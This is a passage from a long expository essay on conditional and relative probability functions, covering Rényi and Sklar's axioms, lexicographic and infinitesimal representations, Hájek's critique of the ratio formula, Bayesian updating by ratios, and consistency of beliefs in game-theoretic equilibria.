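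Rényi also allowed several such measures, arranged in order. As Halpern (2018) describes in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, exactly one of these measures assigns each condition B a positive, finite value, and dividing by that value gives the probabilities given B. Rényi proved that every conditional probability arises in this way if the union of any two conditions is also a condition.

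An example of Halpern's with four outcomes shows what can go wrong without this proviso. Suppose only pairs of outcomes can serve as conditions:

| Condition | Conditional probabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | R(1, 2) = 1 |
| 2 or 4 | 2/3 and 1/3 | R(2, 4) = 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 1/2 and 1/2 | R(4, 3) = 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 1/3 and 2/3 | R(3, 1) = 2 |

Multiplying the four ratios makes outcome 1 four times as likely as itself. The multiplication rule does not exclude this, because it connects two different conditions only when one contains the other. Sklar's composition axiom does exclude it, because R(1, 4) would have to be both 2 (going through outcome 2) and 1/2 (going through outcome 3). Myrvold notes that in a later book Rényi required the union of two conditions to be a condition.

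### From ratios to conditional probabilities and back

On a finite set of outcomes, totally comparable relative probability functions contain exactly the same information as primitive conditional probabilities that allow every event except ∅ as a condition. To get from ratios to conditional probabilities, we set

P(A | B) = R(A and B, B).

We calculate P(A | B) with Sklar's formula for events, choosing the reference outcome k from the most likely possibility class that has a member in B. If S(X) is the sum of R(x, k) over all outcomes x in X, then P(A | B) = S(A and B)/S(B). The denominator is positive and finite, the conditional probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, and P(B | B) = 1.

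To check the multiplication rule, we choose k from the most likely class with a member in C. Then P(A and B | C) = S(A and B and C)/S(C), and P(B | C) = S(B and C)/S(C). If S(B and C) is zero, both sides of the rule are zero. Otherwise "B and C" has a member in the same class as k, so we can also use k when conditioning on "B and C", and P(A | B and C) = S(A and B and C)/S(B and C). Multiplying this by P(B | C) cancels S(B and C) and gives P(A and B | C).

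In the other direction, we set

R(A, B) = P(A | A or B) / P(B | A or B).

This ratio can never be 0/0 if at least one of the events is possible. The event "A or B" has probability 1 given itself, so the numerator and denominator must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. Dividing the absolute probabilities of an edge and a corner failed because almost all the probability belonged to a face. Here we condition on "A or B", which includes only the two events we want to compare. If both are ∅, we set the ratio to 1, as the identity axiom requires.

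The identity and inverse axioms follow at once. For composition, take three outcomes a, b and c, and let p, q and s be their probabilities given "a, b or c". By the multiplication rule, the ratio of any two of the outcomes is the quotient of these probabilities unless both are zero. There are four cases:

- If q is positive, it cancels, as it did when we derived ratios from absolute probabilities, so the product is R(a, c) or *.
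- If q is zero and p and s are positive, the product is ∞ × 0 = *.
- If only p is positive, R(a, b) and R(a, c) are both infinite, and the product is infinite or *.
- If only s is positive, R(b, c) and R(a, c) are both 0, and the product is 0 or *.

So R(a, c) always matches the product. Converting R into P and back also returns the original ratios, because R(a, b) is the quotient of R(a, {a, b}) and R(b, {a, b}). Likewise, converting P into R and back returns the original conditional probabilities.

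### One die in three forms

Suppose once more that a face is infinitely more likely than an edge or a corner, and that an edge is twice as likely as a corner. The first formula gives these conditional probabilities:

| Condition | Face | Edge | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, edge or corner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Face or edge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Face or corner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge or corner | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

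Each outcome also has probability 1 given itself. The second formula recovers R(edge, corner) = (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and R(face, edge) = 1/0 = ∞.

To get the third form, a lexicographic system, we divide the weights in each possibility class by their sum. The face is a class by itself, so the first distribution is (1, 0, 0). The edge and corner have weights 2 and 1, so the second is (0, 2/3, 1/3). To find P(A | B), we apply the ratio formula to the first distribution in the list that gives B a positive probability. For the condition "edge or corner", that is the second distribution.

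We can also build the list from the conditional probabilities alone. The smallest event with absolute probability 1 is "face". Given that this doesn't happen, the smallest event with probability 1 is "edge or corner", and then no outcomes are left. Peter Hammond used lists of this kind in a 1994 proof for finite spaces, which Halpern extends to Popper's less restrictive choice of conditions. We can read the list as a series of hypotheses. A person relies on the first until something happens that had probability zero under it, and then turns to the next.

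The translation works only for lists whose distributions do not overlap. Halpern considers two outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/2) in the first distribution and (1, 0) in the second. Someone who uses this list would rather win £1 on the first outcome than on the second, but would rather win any larger amount on the second than £1 on the first. No primitive conditional probability on two outcomes can represent these preferences.

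### Infinitesimals, and where infinite spaces separate the forms

We can also give the unlikely outcomes infinitesimal probabilities. If a face, an edge and a corner have probabilities 1 − ε, 2ε/3 and ε/3, where ε is a positive infinitesimal, the ratio formula works for every possible condition. For example, the probability of an edge, given an edge or a corner, is (2ε/3)/ε = 2/3. Sklar used the same formulas with an ordinary small number e that shrinks toward a limit, but ε is fixed.

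Halpern counts two systems as equivalent if they rank all gambles with real-valued payoffs the same way by expected value. On a finite space, every lexicographic system is equivalent to one with infinitesimals, and vice versa. To convert a list of three distributions, we add them with weights 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε². The choice of infinitesimal ε doesn't affect the ranking.

Infinite spaces complicate these relationships. In this table, a list is "structured" if each distribution gives probability 1 to some event that has probability zero in all the earlier ones.

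| Forms compared | Finite spaces | Infinite spaces, countably additive | Infinite spaces, finitely additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities and structured lists | Equivalent | Equivalent | Some conditional probabilities have no list |
| Lists of any kind and infinitesimals | Equivalent | Infinitesimals are more general | Infinitesimals are more general |
| Conditional probabilities and infinitesimals | Equivalent if infinitesimal differences do not count | Same | Same |

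In 1986, Wolfgang Spohn proved the countably additive result in the first row. The lists in this result can be longer than any ordinary sequence. For a random point in an interval, the first distribution could be uniform, and each later one could give probability 1 to a single point. Given that the point is either 1/4 or 3/4, such a list assigns probability 1 to whichever of the two comes first.

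Robert Stalnaker suggested a finitely additive example that no list of distributions can represent. The outcomes are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the events are the finite sets and their complements. Given a finite set, all its members are equally likely. Given the complement of a finite set, every finite set has probability zero. If a list represented this example, its first distribution to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number that same probability, because any two numbers are equally likely given that one of them occurs. But infinitely many equal positive probabilities add up to more than 1. Rényi's measures avoid the problem because they can have an infinite total, so one of them can count the members of a set.

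In another of Halpern's examples, each whole number is infinitely more likely than all smaller ones. The distribution for 1 would have to come before the one for 0, the distribution for 2 before that, and so on without end, so the list would have no first distribution and a lexicographic comparison could not start.

Infinitesimals can represent Stalnaker's example if every number has probability ε. A set of n numbers then has probability nε, and its complement has 1 − nε. Even countable additivity does not make infinitesimals and lists equivalent. Halpern gives an infinite sequence of outcomes the probabilities 1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2 and so on. An equivalent list would start with the distribution 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and a later distribution would have to add some positive multiple of the corrections +1, −1, +1/2, −1/2 and so on. But the corrections shrink more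 slowly than the probabilities, so any positive multiple would eventually make a probability negative.

The philosopher Vann McGee proved much of the result in the last row of the table in 1994 and concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees. If ε is infinitesimal, two outcomes with probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε have the same conditional probabilities as two outcomes with probability 1/2 each, once we ignore infinitesimal differences. But someone with the first pair of probabilities prefers a bet on the first outcome to an equal bet on the second, while someone with the second pair is indifferent.

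### Should every possible event have positive probability?

Infinitesimals allow regularity, the requirement that every possible event be more likely than ∅, to hold even for a random point in an interval. Hájek lists John Kemeny, Rudolf Carnap and Abner Shimony among those who regard regularity as a condition of rational belief. One argument for it concerns bets. If a person's probability for an event is the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, then someone who gives a possible event probability zero will hand over such a ticket for nothing. They might lose £1 and cannot gain anything. Regularity would also make the ratio formula work for every possible condition, since the denominator would be positive.

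Ordinary learning conflicts with regularity because updating on evidence gives some possible events probability zero. For example, once you learn that a die landed on an odd number, the even faces have probability zero. You can keep regularity only if evidence never makes you certain of anything. Hájek adds that an omniscient being would count as irrational under regularity, because it would know which possible world was actual. Spohn objected that Carnap's version, which gives only contradictions probability zero, avoids the problem instead of solving it. Makinson says this version abolishes "by fiat" the distinction between the logically impossible and the totally improbable.

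Hájek also calls infinitesimal probabilities "ineffable". In one standard construction, an infinitesimal is a class of infinite sequences of real numbers, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a "big" set of positions. Nobody can write down the required sorting of sets into big and small, which is the same kind that Vovk's model of Kolmogorov's Remark II uses, so nobody can specify exactly which infinitesimal they have given to an event. The objection does not apply to the simplest system in Halpern's paper because that system is explicit. It adds a single infinitesimal ε to the real numbers, along with whatever arithmetic then requires. This is enough for any finite space and for Stalnaker's example, though Halpern notes that no single system is enough for all infinite spaces.

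Countable additivity causes a further difficulty. The sums 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... normally converge to 1 because 1 is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. With an infinitesimal ε, 1 − ε is a smaller number that none of them exceeds. Halpern avoids this problem by taking limits of the real and infinitesimal parts separately, but this has odd results. Suppose the first two outcomes have probabilities 1/3 − ε and 1/3 + ε, and the rest have probabilities 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, which add up to 1/3. Any finite number of the remaining outcomes are together less likely than the first outcome, but all of them together are more likely. Orders with this property violate Villegas's condition of monotone continuity.

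### Hájek's case against the ratio formula

As Hájek points out, people had an idea of how likely one thing is given another long before Kolmogorov, and they rely on it when they talk about learning, causes and choices. Mathematicians can define the symbol P(A | B) however they like, but if the ratio formula is meant as an analysis of that earlier idea, it is wrong if a conditional probability exists where the ratio does not.

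Hájek's Four Horn theorem shows that problem cases for the ratio are unavoidable. Suppose that there are uncountably many outcomes (no single sequence can contain them all, as with the points in an interval) and that the events form an uncountable collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". Then any assignment of probabilities has uncountably many problem cases of at least one of four kinds: probabilities that are zero, infinitesimal, vague (ranges instead of single values) or missing.

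The proof begins with assignments that have no vague values. Given uncountably many mutually exclusive sets of outcomes, a single sequence can contain all those with an ordinary positive probability, by the argument already used for the points in an interval. Uncountably many sets remain, and each has probability zero, an infinitesimal probability or no probability at all. At least one of these three groups must be uncountable, because if each fitted into a sequence, we could merge the three sequences into one containing all the remaining sets.

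If an assignment is vague, at least two probability functions compatible with it disagree about some event D. If they agree about an event A that is incompatible with D, they must disagree about "A or D". There are uncountably many events incompatible with D or uncountably many incompatible with "not D", and the argument works in either case.

The theorem alone does not refute the ratio formula, because a defender can reply that conditional probabilities don't exist in these cases either. Hájek therefore needs examples in which they clearly do. In the most persuasive ones, the condition has no assigned probability, rather than a probability of zero. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2. But you may know nothing about Joe and have no probability for whether he will toss it, so you can't calculate the ratio. Similarly, quantum mechanics gives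 the probability of a result if a physicist makes a certain measurement, but not the probability that the physicist will choose to make it. Some philosophers also hold that people making a decision cannot assign probabilities to their own choices, although they need the probability of each consequence given each choice.

Hájek argues that there may be no objective probability of a toss either. Someone could toss a coin daily for one day, then stop for one day, toss for two days, stop for two, toss for four, stop for four, and so on. The proportion of days with a toss keeps moving between 1/2 and about 2/3, so it has no limit. The proportion of heads among the tosses can still tend to 1/2.

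A defender of the ratio formula can represent your opinion about Joe with a set of probability functions. The functions assign different probabilities to Joe tossing the coin, but the ratio is 1/2 for every function that gives a toss positive probability. Hájek replies that this replaces the ratio formula with a different analysis. It also needs conditional probability to explain which functions belong in the set, and it attributes a range of opinions about Joe to you when you may have none. Still, the defender's approach shows that one can handle the example without making conditional probability primitive.

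Another reply is that we can know a ratio without knowing either of its terms. If two children balance on a seesaw, we know they weigh the same without knowing what they weigh. Hájek objects that the children do have weights, whereas a ratio of two probabilities that don't exist makes no sense. His objection counts against ratios of absolute probabilities, but not against Sklar's theory, where R("heads and toss", "toss") = 1/2 can be basic even if the toss has no absolute probability.

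Hájek concludes that the ratio formula is a constraint on conditional probabilities rather than an analysis of them. In his view, the formula holds whenever both terms have precise values and the denominator is positive, but conditional probability itself should be primitive. He adds that even seemingly absolute probabilities depend on background assumptions. Makinson is not convinced by this last point, because a function P(A | B) still depends on the choice of the set of all outcomes, and adding a third place would not remove that dependence. For Makinson, the good reason to treat conditional probability as primitive is practical, because doing so makes it possible to express things that the ratio formula cannot.

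### Are zero-probability conditions worth having?

Myrvold doubts that we need to express most of these things. Hájek finds it obvious that if a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1 is either 1/4 or 3/4, each has probability 1/2. Myrvold asks the same question about the number's square root, which must then be either 1/2 or √3/2. The square root falls in a short interval around √3/2 about 1.73 times as often as in an equally short one around 1/2, which suggests that 1/2 has a probability of about 0.37. But the square root is 1/2 exactly when the number is 1/4, so the same event would have two different probabilities given the same condition.

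We can avoid the contradiction by making any two points equally likely under every distribution that gives single points probability zero. But then 1/2 and 9/10 are equally likely, given that one of them occurs, even under a distribution with a very sharp peak at 1/2. The uniform distribution does not require this choice, just as it does not settle the question about great circles that troubled Kolmogorov.

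Sometimes no choice of ratios satisfies every reasonable requirement. The philosopher Cian Dorr imagines a fair coin tossed every day through an infinite past and an infinite future. Let "past" be the event that it landed heads on every past day, and "future" the event that it will land heads on every future day. Both have probability zero. The tosses are independent, so heads today should have probability 1/2 given either event. No day is special, so the ratios should stay the same if we move every event forward by one day.

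These requirements conflict if R(past, future) is a positive, finite number r. Let t be the probability of heads today given "past", and s its probability given "future". By composition, R(past, "heads today and future") = r/s and R("past and heads today", future) = t × r. Moving forward by one day turns the first pair of events into the second, so the two ratios must be equal. So s × t = 1, and since neither can be more than 1, both must be 1. Heads today would then be certain given "past", although all the tosses are independent.

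Dorr accepts this result and gives up independence. Myrvold would rather keep both requirements and leave the probabilities given "past" and "future" undefined. A theory with undefined ratios lets us give up less, because the proof fails if R(past, future) = *, even when both conditional probabilities of heads today are 1/2.

Statistics seems to need probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, because statisticians constantly calculate the probability of data given an exact value of an unknown quantity. Myrvold adapts an example from Thomas Bayes. Someone throws a ball onto a square table with sides of length 1, and it lands at a distance x from the left side. Given x, a second ball lands to the left of the first with probability x. This conditional probability makes sense even though each exact value of x has probability zero.

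Myrvold has no objection to conditional probabilities here, because the experiment singles out x as the relevant quantity. But we can do without them by treating x as a function for calculating other probabilities. The probability that the first ball lands in the left half of the table and the second lands to its left is the area under the line y = x from 0 to 1/2, which is 1/8. Dividing by 1/2, the probability that the first ball lands in the left half, gives a conditional probability of 1/4 by the ordinary ratio formula. Changing the function at a single value of x would not change any such result.

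This reply weakens the case for conditioning on events of probability zero, but it does not affect the example of Joe's coin. The condition in that example has no probability at all, and Myrvold's remedy of using only conditions with positive probability does not give it one.

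## Multiplying ratios in learning and in games

Most of the evidence people learn from had a positive probability beforehand, and in those cases ratios shorten the calculation. Multiplying ratios fails when one factor is zero and another is infinite. This can happen when evidence supports a hypothesis that someone had ruled out, or when either of two players in a game may have made a move that nobody expected.

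### Bayes' rule without a normalising constant

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h₁ after some evidence D (its posterior probability) from its probability beforehand (its prior probability):

P(h₁ | D) = P(D | h₁) × P(h₁) / P(D).

To find P(D), we have to add up P(D | h) × P(h) over every hypothesis h. But the formula for a second hypothesis h₂ contains the same P(D), which cancels when we divide one posterior probability by the other:

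R(h₁, h₂ | D) = (P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)) × R(h₁, h₂).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, so the posterior ratio is the likelihood ratio times the prior ratio. If the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, each new piece multiplies the result by its own likelihood ratio, and the order of the pieces doesn't matter.

Sklar proves that multiplying two relative probability functions entry by entry gives another function that satisfies the axioms. To show that likelihood ratios form such a function, Sklar equates them with the ratio of "D and h₁" to "D and h₂", which is correct only if the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. The conclusion still holds because likelihoods, like absolute probabilities, are non-negative numbers, and their ratios satisfy the axioms for the same reason.

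### A noisy channel

Suppose someone sends one of four messages: north, south, east or west. The message arrives intact with probability 0.6. Otherwise noise replaces it with one of the four at random, possibly the original. If the sender chose north, the receiver gets "north" with probability 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7. If the sender chose any other direction, the receiver gets "north" with probability 0.4/4 = 0.1. Receiving "north" once favours north over each alternative by 7 to 1.

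The sender now repeats the message several times. Each "north" multiplies the ratio of north to south by 7, each "south" divides it by 7, and "east" and "west" leave it unchanged. If all four messages were equally likely at first, three receptions of "north" and one of "south" give

R(north, south | D) = 7³ / 7 = 49.

For K messages that arrive intact with probability p, Sklar's general formula is

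R(h₁, h₂ | D) = (1 + pK/(1 − p))^(c₁ − c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ count how often each message arrived. Only the difference between the counts matters, so 103 receptions against 101 also give 49. A different prior adds one more factor. If south was ten times as likely as north to begin with, the posterior ratio is 4.9.

We can still find the absolute probabilities. Compared with east, which never arrived, the four messages have ratios of 343, 7, 1 and 1. These add up to 352, so north has probability 343/352, or about 0.974.

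### Sampling with ratios alone

With four messages, the sum is easy to calculate. But if the sender describes a route by sending 100 directions, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible routes. If some are more likely than others beforehand (for example, because travellers seldom double back), there may be no short formula for the sum. Comparing two routes that differ in one direction is still easy, because we need only the likelihood ratio for that direction and the prior ratio of the two routes.

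Many methods for exploring a large set of hypotheses use only such comparisons. Hill climbing, for example, moves to a more likely neighbour until there is none. The Metropolis algorithm, named after the physicist Nicholas Metropolis, instead draws a random sample in which each hypothesis appears in proportion to its posterior probability. It repeats three steps:

1. From the current hypothesis h, pick a neighbour h' at random, using a method that would be equally likely to pick h from h'.
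2. If R(h', h) is 1 or more, move to h'.
3. If R(h', h) is less than 1, move to h' with probability R(h', h), and otherwise stay at h and count it again.

In the channel example, the walk always accepts a proposed move from south to north, but accepts a proposed move from north to south only one time in 49. Moves in the two directions balance when the walk spends 49 times as long at north as at south. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbours. As long as the walk can reach every hypothesis, the share of time it spends at each one approaches that hypothesis's posterior probability, even though each step uses only ratios of posterior probabilities.

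Sklar takes this as a practical reason to work with relative probabilities. But the algorithm needs ratios that are positive and finite. If R(h', h) is zero, the walk never moves from h to h', and if it is undefined, step 3 cannot be carried out.

### When evidence contradicts a zero

Someone considers a die infinitely less likely to be misprinted, with a seven in place of the six, than to be ordinary, so their prior ratio of misprinted to ordinary is 0. They roll the die and see a seven. A misprinted die shows a seven with probability 1/6 and an ordinary one with probability zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. The posterior ratio is ∞ × 0 = *, even though the evidence seems as strong as it could be.

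Sklar proves that a prior ratio of zero can only stay zero or become undefined, whatever the evidence. An undefined ratio, written *, stays undefined because * times anything is *. Similarly, in computer arithmetic, zero times infinity gives the value NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through later calculations. Statisticians try to avoid the problem by following Cromwell's rule, which advises against giving any possibility a prior probability of zero.

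That advice is not enough if the likelihoods can be zero. Suppose the receiver believes the channel is perfect (p = 1) and starts with all four messages equally likely. Receiving "north" makes north infinitely more likely than south. If "south" then arrives, the likelihood ratio of north to south is zero, and the posterior ratio is ∞ × 0 = *. The ratio would stay * even if "north" arrived another hundred times.

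The person can avoid the problem by using a totally comparable function on pairs of hypothesis and evidence, such as "misprinted die, seven seen". After seeing a seven, they compare that pair with "ordinary die, seven seen", which covers cases such as misreading the die. Both pairs had probability zero, but the function still gives the ratio of the first to the second. The ratio is positive and finite if a misprint is as likely as a misreading, and infinite if a misreading is infinitely less likely than a misprint.

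Bayes' rule for ratios is then a case of the composition axiom. To compare "h₁ and D" with "h₂ and D", we can go through h₁ and h₂, which gives the product

P(D | h₁) × R(h₁, h₂) × 1/P(D | h₂).

This product is the right-hand side of the rule. Composition only requires the posterior ratio to match the product, so if the product is *, the posterior ratio can have any value. The step-by-step update rule sets the posterior ratio equal to the product, which discards any value the joint function would have supplied.

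We can get a joint function for the perfect channel by letting the message fail to arrive intact with a small probability e and taking the limit of the ratios as e shrinks to zero. After the receiver gets "north" and then "south", the two methods give different results:

| Ratio | Updating step by step | Joint function |
|---|---|---|
| R(north, south) | * | 1 |
| R(north, east) | * | ∞ |
| R(east, west) | * | 1 |

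One reception was wrong if the sender chose north or south, and both were wrong if the sender chose east or west. If we ignore factors that tend to 1, one error has probability e/4 and two errors have probability (e/4)². If a third reception were "north", north would become infinitely more likely than south under the joint function.

A modeller can't always build the joint function from a prior and a set of likelihoods. Sklar considers a top-level function that compares several groups of outcomes and a separate function within each group. Here each hypothesis is a group, and its outcomes are the possible pieces of evidence. If all these functions are totally comparable, the combined function is too, provided that two conditions hold. At most one group may contain outcomes with a ratio of zero to others in the group, and that group must not be infinitely more likely than any other. The ordinary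 die breaks the second condition, because seeing a seven has a ratio of zero to its other results and an ordinary die is infinitely more likely than a misprinted one. The modeller therefore has to compare misprints with misreadings directly.

To store a relative probability function on a computer, Sklar proposes recording three things:

- the possibility class of each outcome,
- the logarithm of its weight within that class, and
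- how each two classes compare, as ∞, 0, 1 or *.

The ratio of two outcomes is the comparison of their classes times e^(the difference between their logarithms), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. On the noisy channel, all four messages are in one class, and the logarithms for north and south are about 5.84 and 1.95, so the ratio of north to south is e^3.89, or about 49. Logarithms keep extremely small weights within the range a computer can store. New evidence can split a class. On the perfect channel, the first "north" puts north above the other three messages and makes those three incomparable with one another.

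### Unexpected moves in games

Suppose everyone is certain that one player in a game will choose x and another will choose y. Let x' and y' be unexpected alternatives, each with probability zero, and suppose the two players choose independently. A third player learns that something unexpected has happened, but not who did it, and wants to compare (x', y) with (x, y'). Going through (x, y) gives

R((x', y), (x, y')) = R(x', x) × R(y, y') = 0 × ∞ = *.

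As with the two throws of the die, the answer depends on how fast each probability shrinks. If both players make mistakes with probability e, the ratio is 1, but if the probabilities are e for x' and e² for y', the ratio tends to infinity as e shrinks. Only the comparison with (x', y') is settled. Two unexpected moves are infinitely less likely than either one alone because, for example, R((x', y'), (x', y)) = R(y', y) = 0.

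*Characterizing Consistency with Monomials* (Streufert, 2007) describes a parent putting identical twin girls to bed. Their giggles sound the same, so a parent who hears giggling can't tell whether it came from the first girl, the second or both. The parent can choose between two punishments, one harder on the first girl and the other harder on the second. Suppose the girls know that the parent would blame the second girl for any noise and choose the punishment that is harder on her. This may be enough to keep both quiet. If so, the giggling never happens, partly because of what the parent would believe if it did.

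Game theorists therefore need to say which beliefs are reasonable after unexpected moves. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed sequential equilibrium, which has two requirements. Every player must choose optimally, given their beliefs, at every point in the game, even those nobody expects to reach. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. To test this, we add small mistakes to the strategies, independently at each decision point, so that every possible move has a positive probability, and then calculate beliefs by Bayes' rule. The given beliefs are consistent if the calculated beliefs approach them along some sequence of such mistakes shrinking to zero. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the theorem that every finite game with numerical payoffs has at least one sequential equilibrium.

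For the twins, consistency lets the parent blame the first girl, the second girl, or each with some probability. It rules out the belief that both were giggling, because that would take two mistakes.

### What many repetitions add

Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*, raises two objections to this definition. First, it can be hard to prove whether a suitable sequence of mistakes exists. Second, the mistakes play no direct role in the requirement that players choose optimally, so consistency needs a justification that doesn't mention them.

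Independence is the natural candidate. Battigalli's version requires that information about one group of players never changes the probabilities of what the others did, even after a surprise. Consistent beliefs always satisfy this condition, and it is enough to settle many cases. For example, a player who sees an unexpected move by one opponent should keep their earlier opinion of what another opponent did. Players can then multiply the separate probabilities whenever their information restricts each opponent's moves separately. "At least one twin giggled" doesn't do this, because what it implies about one girl depends on what the other did. Battigalli proves that independence and consistency are equivalent in games with "observable deviators", where the players can always tell who departed from any given plan.

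In other games, independence in this sense is too weak, as Kohlberg and Reny found. An example with two players shows how it can fail. Each has a usual action, 1, and two unexpected ones, 2 and 3. The table gives the weight of each pair of actions, where e shrinks to zero:

| | Second player: 1 | Second player: 2 | Second player: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: 1 | 1 | 2e | e² |
| First player: 2 | e | e³ | 2e⁴ |
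| First player: 3 | 2e² | e⁴ | e⁵ |

In the limit, each player's action 1 is infinitely more likely than action 2, and action 2 is infinitely more likely than action 3, whatever the other player does. So one player's action gives no information about the other's. But the pair (1, 2) is twice as likely as (2, 1), (2, 3) is twice as likely as (3, 2), and (3, 1) is twice as likely as (1, 3).

Independent mistakes cannot produce these three ratios. Let the first player's probabilities be p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the second player's be q₁, q₂ and q₃, all positive. The three ratios are p₁q₂/p₂q₁, p₂q₃/p₃q₂ and p₃q₁/p₁q₃. Their product is 1 because every factor cancels. It must also be 1 in any limit where the three ratios are positive and finite, but here it is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

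Kohlberg and Reny turn weak independence into strong independence by adding a condition called exchangeability. Battigalli explains their theorem by imagining an observer who watches many separate, identical games and thinks they are independent of one another. Exchangeability means that rearranging one player's actions among the games doesn't change how likely the whole record is. A system of ratios for one game is consistent exactly when, for every number of games, it can be extended to a system for all of them that is exchangeable and treats the games as independent.

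Three games are enough to rule out the table. Since the games are independent, the record (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1) is eight times as likely as the record (2, 1), (3, 2), (1, 3). But in both records each player uses each action once, in a different order, so by exchangeability the records are equally likely. This argument for consistency does not depend on anyone making mistakes, but it assumes that the game at hand could be one of many such games.

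### Replacing sequences with powers

Checking every number of repetitions is no easier than searching for a sequence of mistakes, but Streufert shows that considering mistakes of a simple form is enough. Each action gets an expression c × n^k, which stands for its probability as n grows. The coefficient c is positive, and the exponent k is zero or a negative whole number. Actions with exponent zero keep the probability c, and all others have probability zero in the limit. To find a player's belief, we multiply the expressions along each possible history, keep the histories with the largest exponent and divide each of their coefficients by the sum of those coefficients. If the twins giggle with probabilities n⁻² and n⁻¹, the first giggling alone has exponent −2, the second alone −1 and both together −3, so the parent blames the second girl.

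Such expressions always give consistent beliefs, which is easy to see, but it is harder to prove that they can produce all consistent beliefs, however irregular the original mistakes were. Streufert proves this by adapting the proof of Scott's theorem on comparative probability orders. The exponents must add up along each history, just as the probabilities in Scott's theorem must add up over outcomes, and cancellations like those in the three-game example guarantee that suitable exponents exist. The proof also repairs a gap in the work of Kreps and Wilson, who had derived a ranking of histories without showing that it came from exponents that add up.

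In the earlier version of the paper, Streufert also described consistency without sequences or exponents, using a table of ratios between all combinations of actions. The table must satisfy every cancellation condition of this kind. Many such tables can have the same ratios for each player taken separately, which is one reason the same strategies can be consistent with different beliefs.

*A characterization of consistent assessments using power sequences of strategy profiles* (Dilmé, 2023) reaches nearly the same result by a constructive proof. In one example, a single mistake is about as likely as two other mistakes occurring together, and the original probabilities involve logarithms, exponentials and a sine. Powers with exponents −3, −2 and −1 can replace these probabilities because 3 = 2 + 1. *Lexicographic Numbers in Extensive Form Games* (Dilmé, 2022) replaces the sequences with two-part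 numbers that behave like simplified infinitesimals.

### Should surprises be independent?

Powers make consistency easier to check, but they don't explain why people should treat surprises as independent. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, consider three firm owners, A, B and C, who each decide whether to invest. An owner who invests receives the number of investors minus 3/2, and an owner who doesn't invest receives nothing. A and B decide at the same time, and C decides after seeing B's choice but not A's. In equilibrium all three invest.

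Suppose B unexpectedly doesn't invest. In a sequential equilibrium, C must still believe that A invested, and so expects to gain 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 by investing. But C might suspect that a shock affected both A and B. If C thinks A probably didn't invest, C will stay out.

Merotto and Wolitzky let players hold such beliefs, as long as all beliefs come from one system of conditional probabilities on the complete courses the game could take. This is the same remedy as using a joint function on hypotheses and evidence. We compare "both stayed out" with "only B stayed out" directly instead of multiplying separate ratios for A and B. They also prove that it is enough to give each point in the game a rank and a positive weight. After a surprise, a player considers only the lowest-ranked points that fit what they have seen, and divides each point's weight by the sum of those points' weights. The rank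 and weight correspond to the possibility class and weight in Sklar's data structure.

This freedom weakens the predictions. For example, the parent of the twins may now believe that both girls were giggling, perhaps because one set the other off. But however surprised the players are, they must expect everyone to follow the equilibrium strategies from then on, even if they think a shock explains the past moves.

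In *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023), a person who learns that an event has occurred adopts the belief closest to their old one among those that give the event probability 1. Each person has their own measure of distance. Some measures reproduce Bayes' rule for events of positive probability, and suitable ones can reproduce any system of conditional probabilities for events of probability zero.

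The choice of distance then supplies the missing ratio. Suppose someone assigns probability 1 to a die landing on a face and probability zero to each of two other outcomes, an edge and a corner, and then learns that it landed on an edge or a corner. With ordinary straight-line distance, the closest belief gives each of the two probability 1/2. Counting each edge and each corner as a separate outcome would change this answer, just as it did when we set 0/0 to 1. Another measure can lead the person to use a backup distribution, as in a lexicographic system. That distribution might make an edge twice as likely as a corner. The rule always gives an answer, but whether the answer is reasonable depends on the measure of distance.

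One can also leave some surprises unranked. Siniscalchi (2020), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, imagines that managers at Apple are certain no competitor will release a foldable phone. They would be surprised if Samsung did, and surprised again if Samsung followed it with a foldable tablet. A foldable phone from Huawei would also surprise them. Samsung's tablet is more surprising than its phone because the tablet comes only after the phone. But the managers' beliefs include no ranking of either Samsung product against Huawei's phone, even though the tablet would take two surprises and Huawei's phone only one.

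Suppose the managers compare doing nothing with a plan to invest only if Samsung brings out a phone. If Samsung produces only a phone, doing nothing loses 2 and the plan loses 3. If Huawei produces a phone, the plan does slightly better. Someone using a lexicographic system would have to decide which surprise comes first, and that would determine their choice. Under Siniscalchi's rule, a person strictly prefers one option to another only if every lexicographic system that fits their beliefs ranks it higher, so the managers prefer neither. If the plan had no advantage in Huawei's case, every such system would rank doing nothing higher, and the managers could choose without comparing the two surprises.

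## Points and curves of probability zero in continuous spaces

We found missing ratios between finitely many outcomes by giving the outcomes small positive probabilities and letting these shrink. When each point of an interval has probability zero, we can compare two points by comparing small intervals around them. Statisticians normally make this comparison with a probability density, a curve whose area above any stretch of the interval equals the probability of that stretch.

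### Densities as ratios

Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose side x, in metres, has density 2x between 0 and 1. The probability that x lies between u and a larger value v is then v² − u². The density is 1 at x = 1/2 and 1/2 at x = 1/4, so R(1/2, 1/4) seems to be 2.

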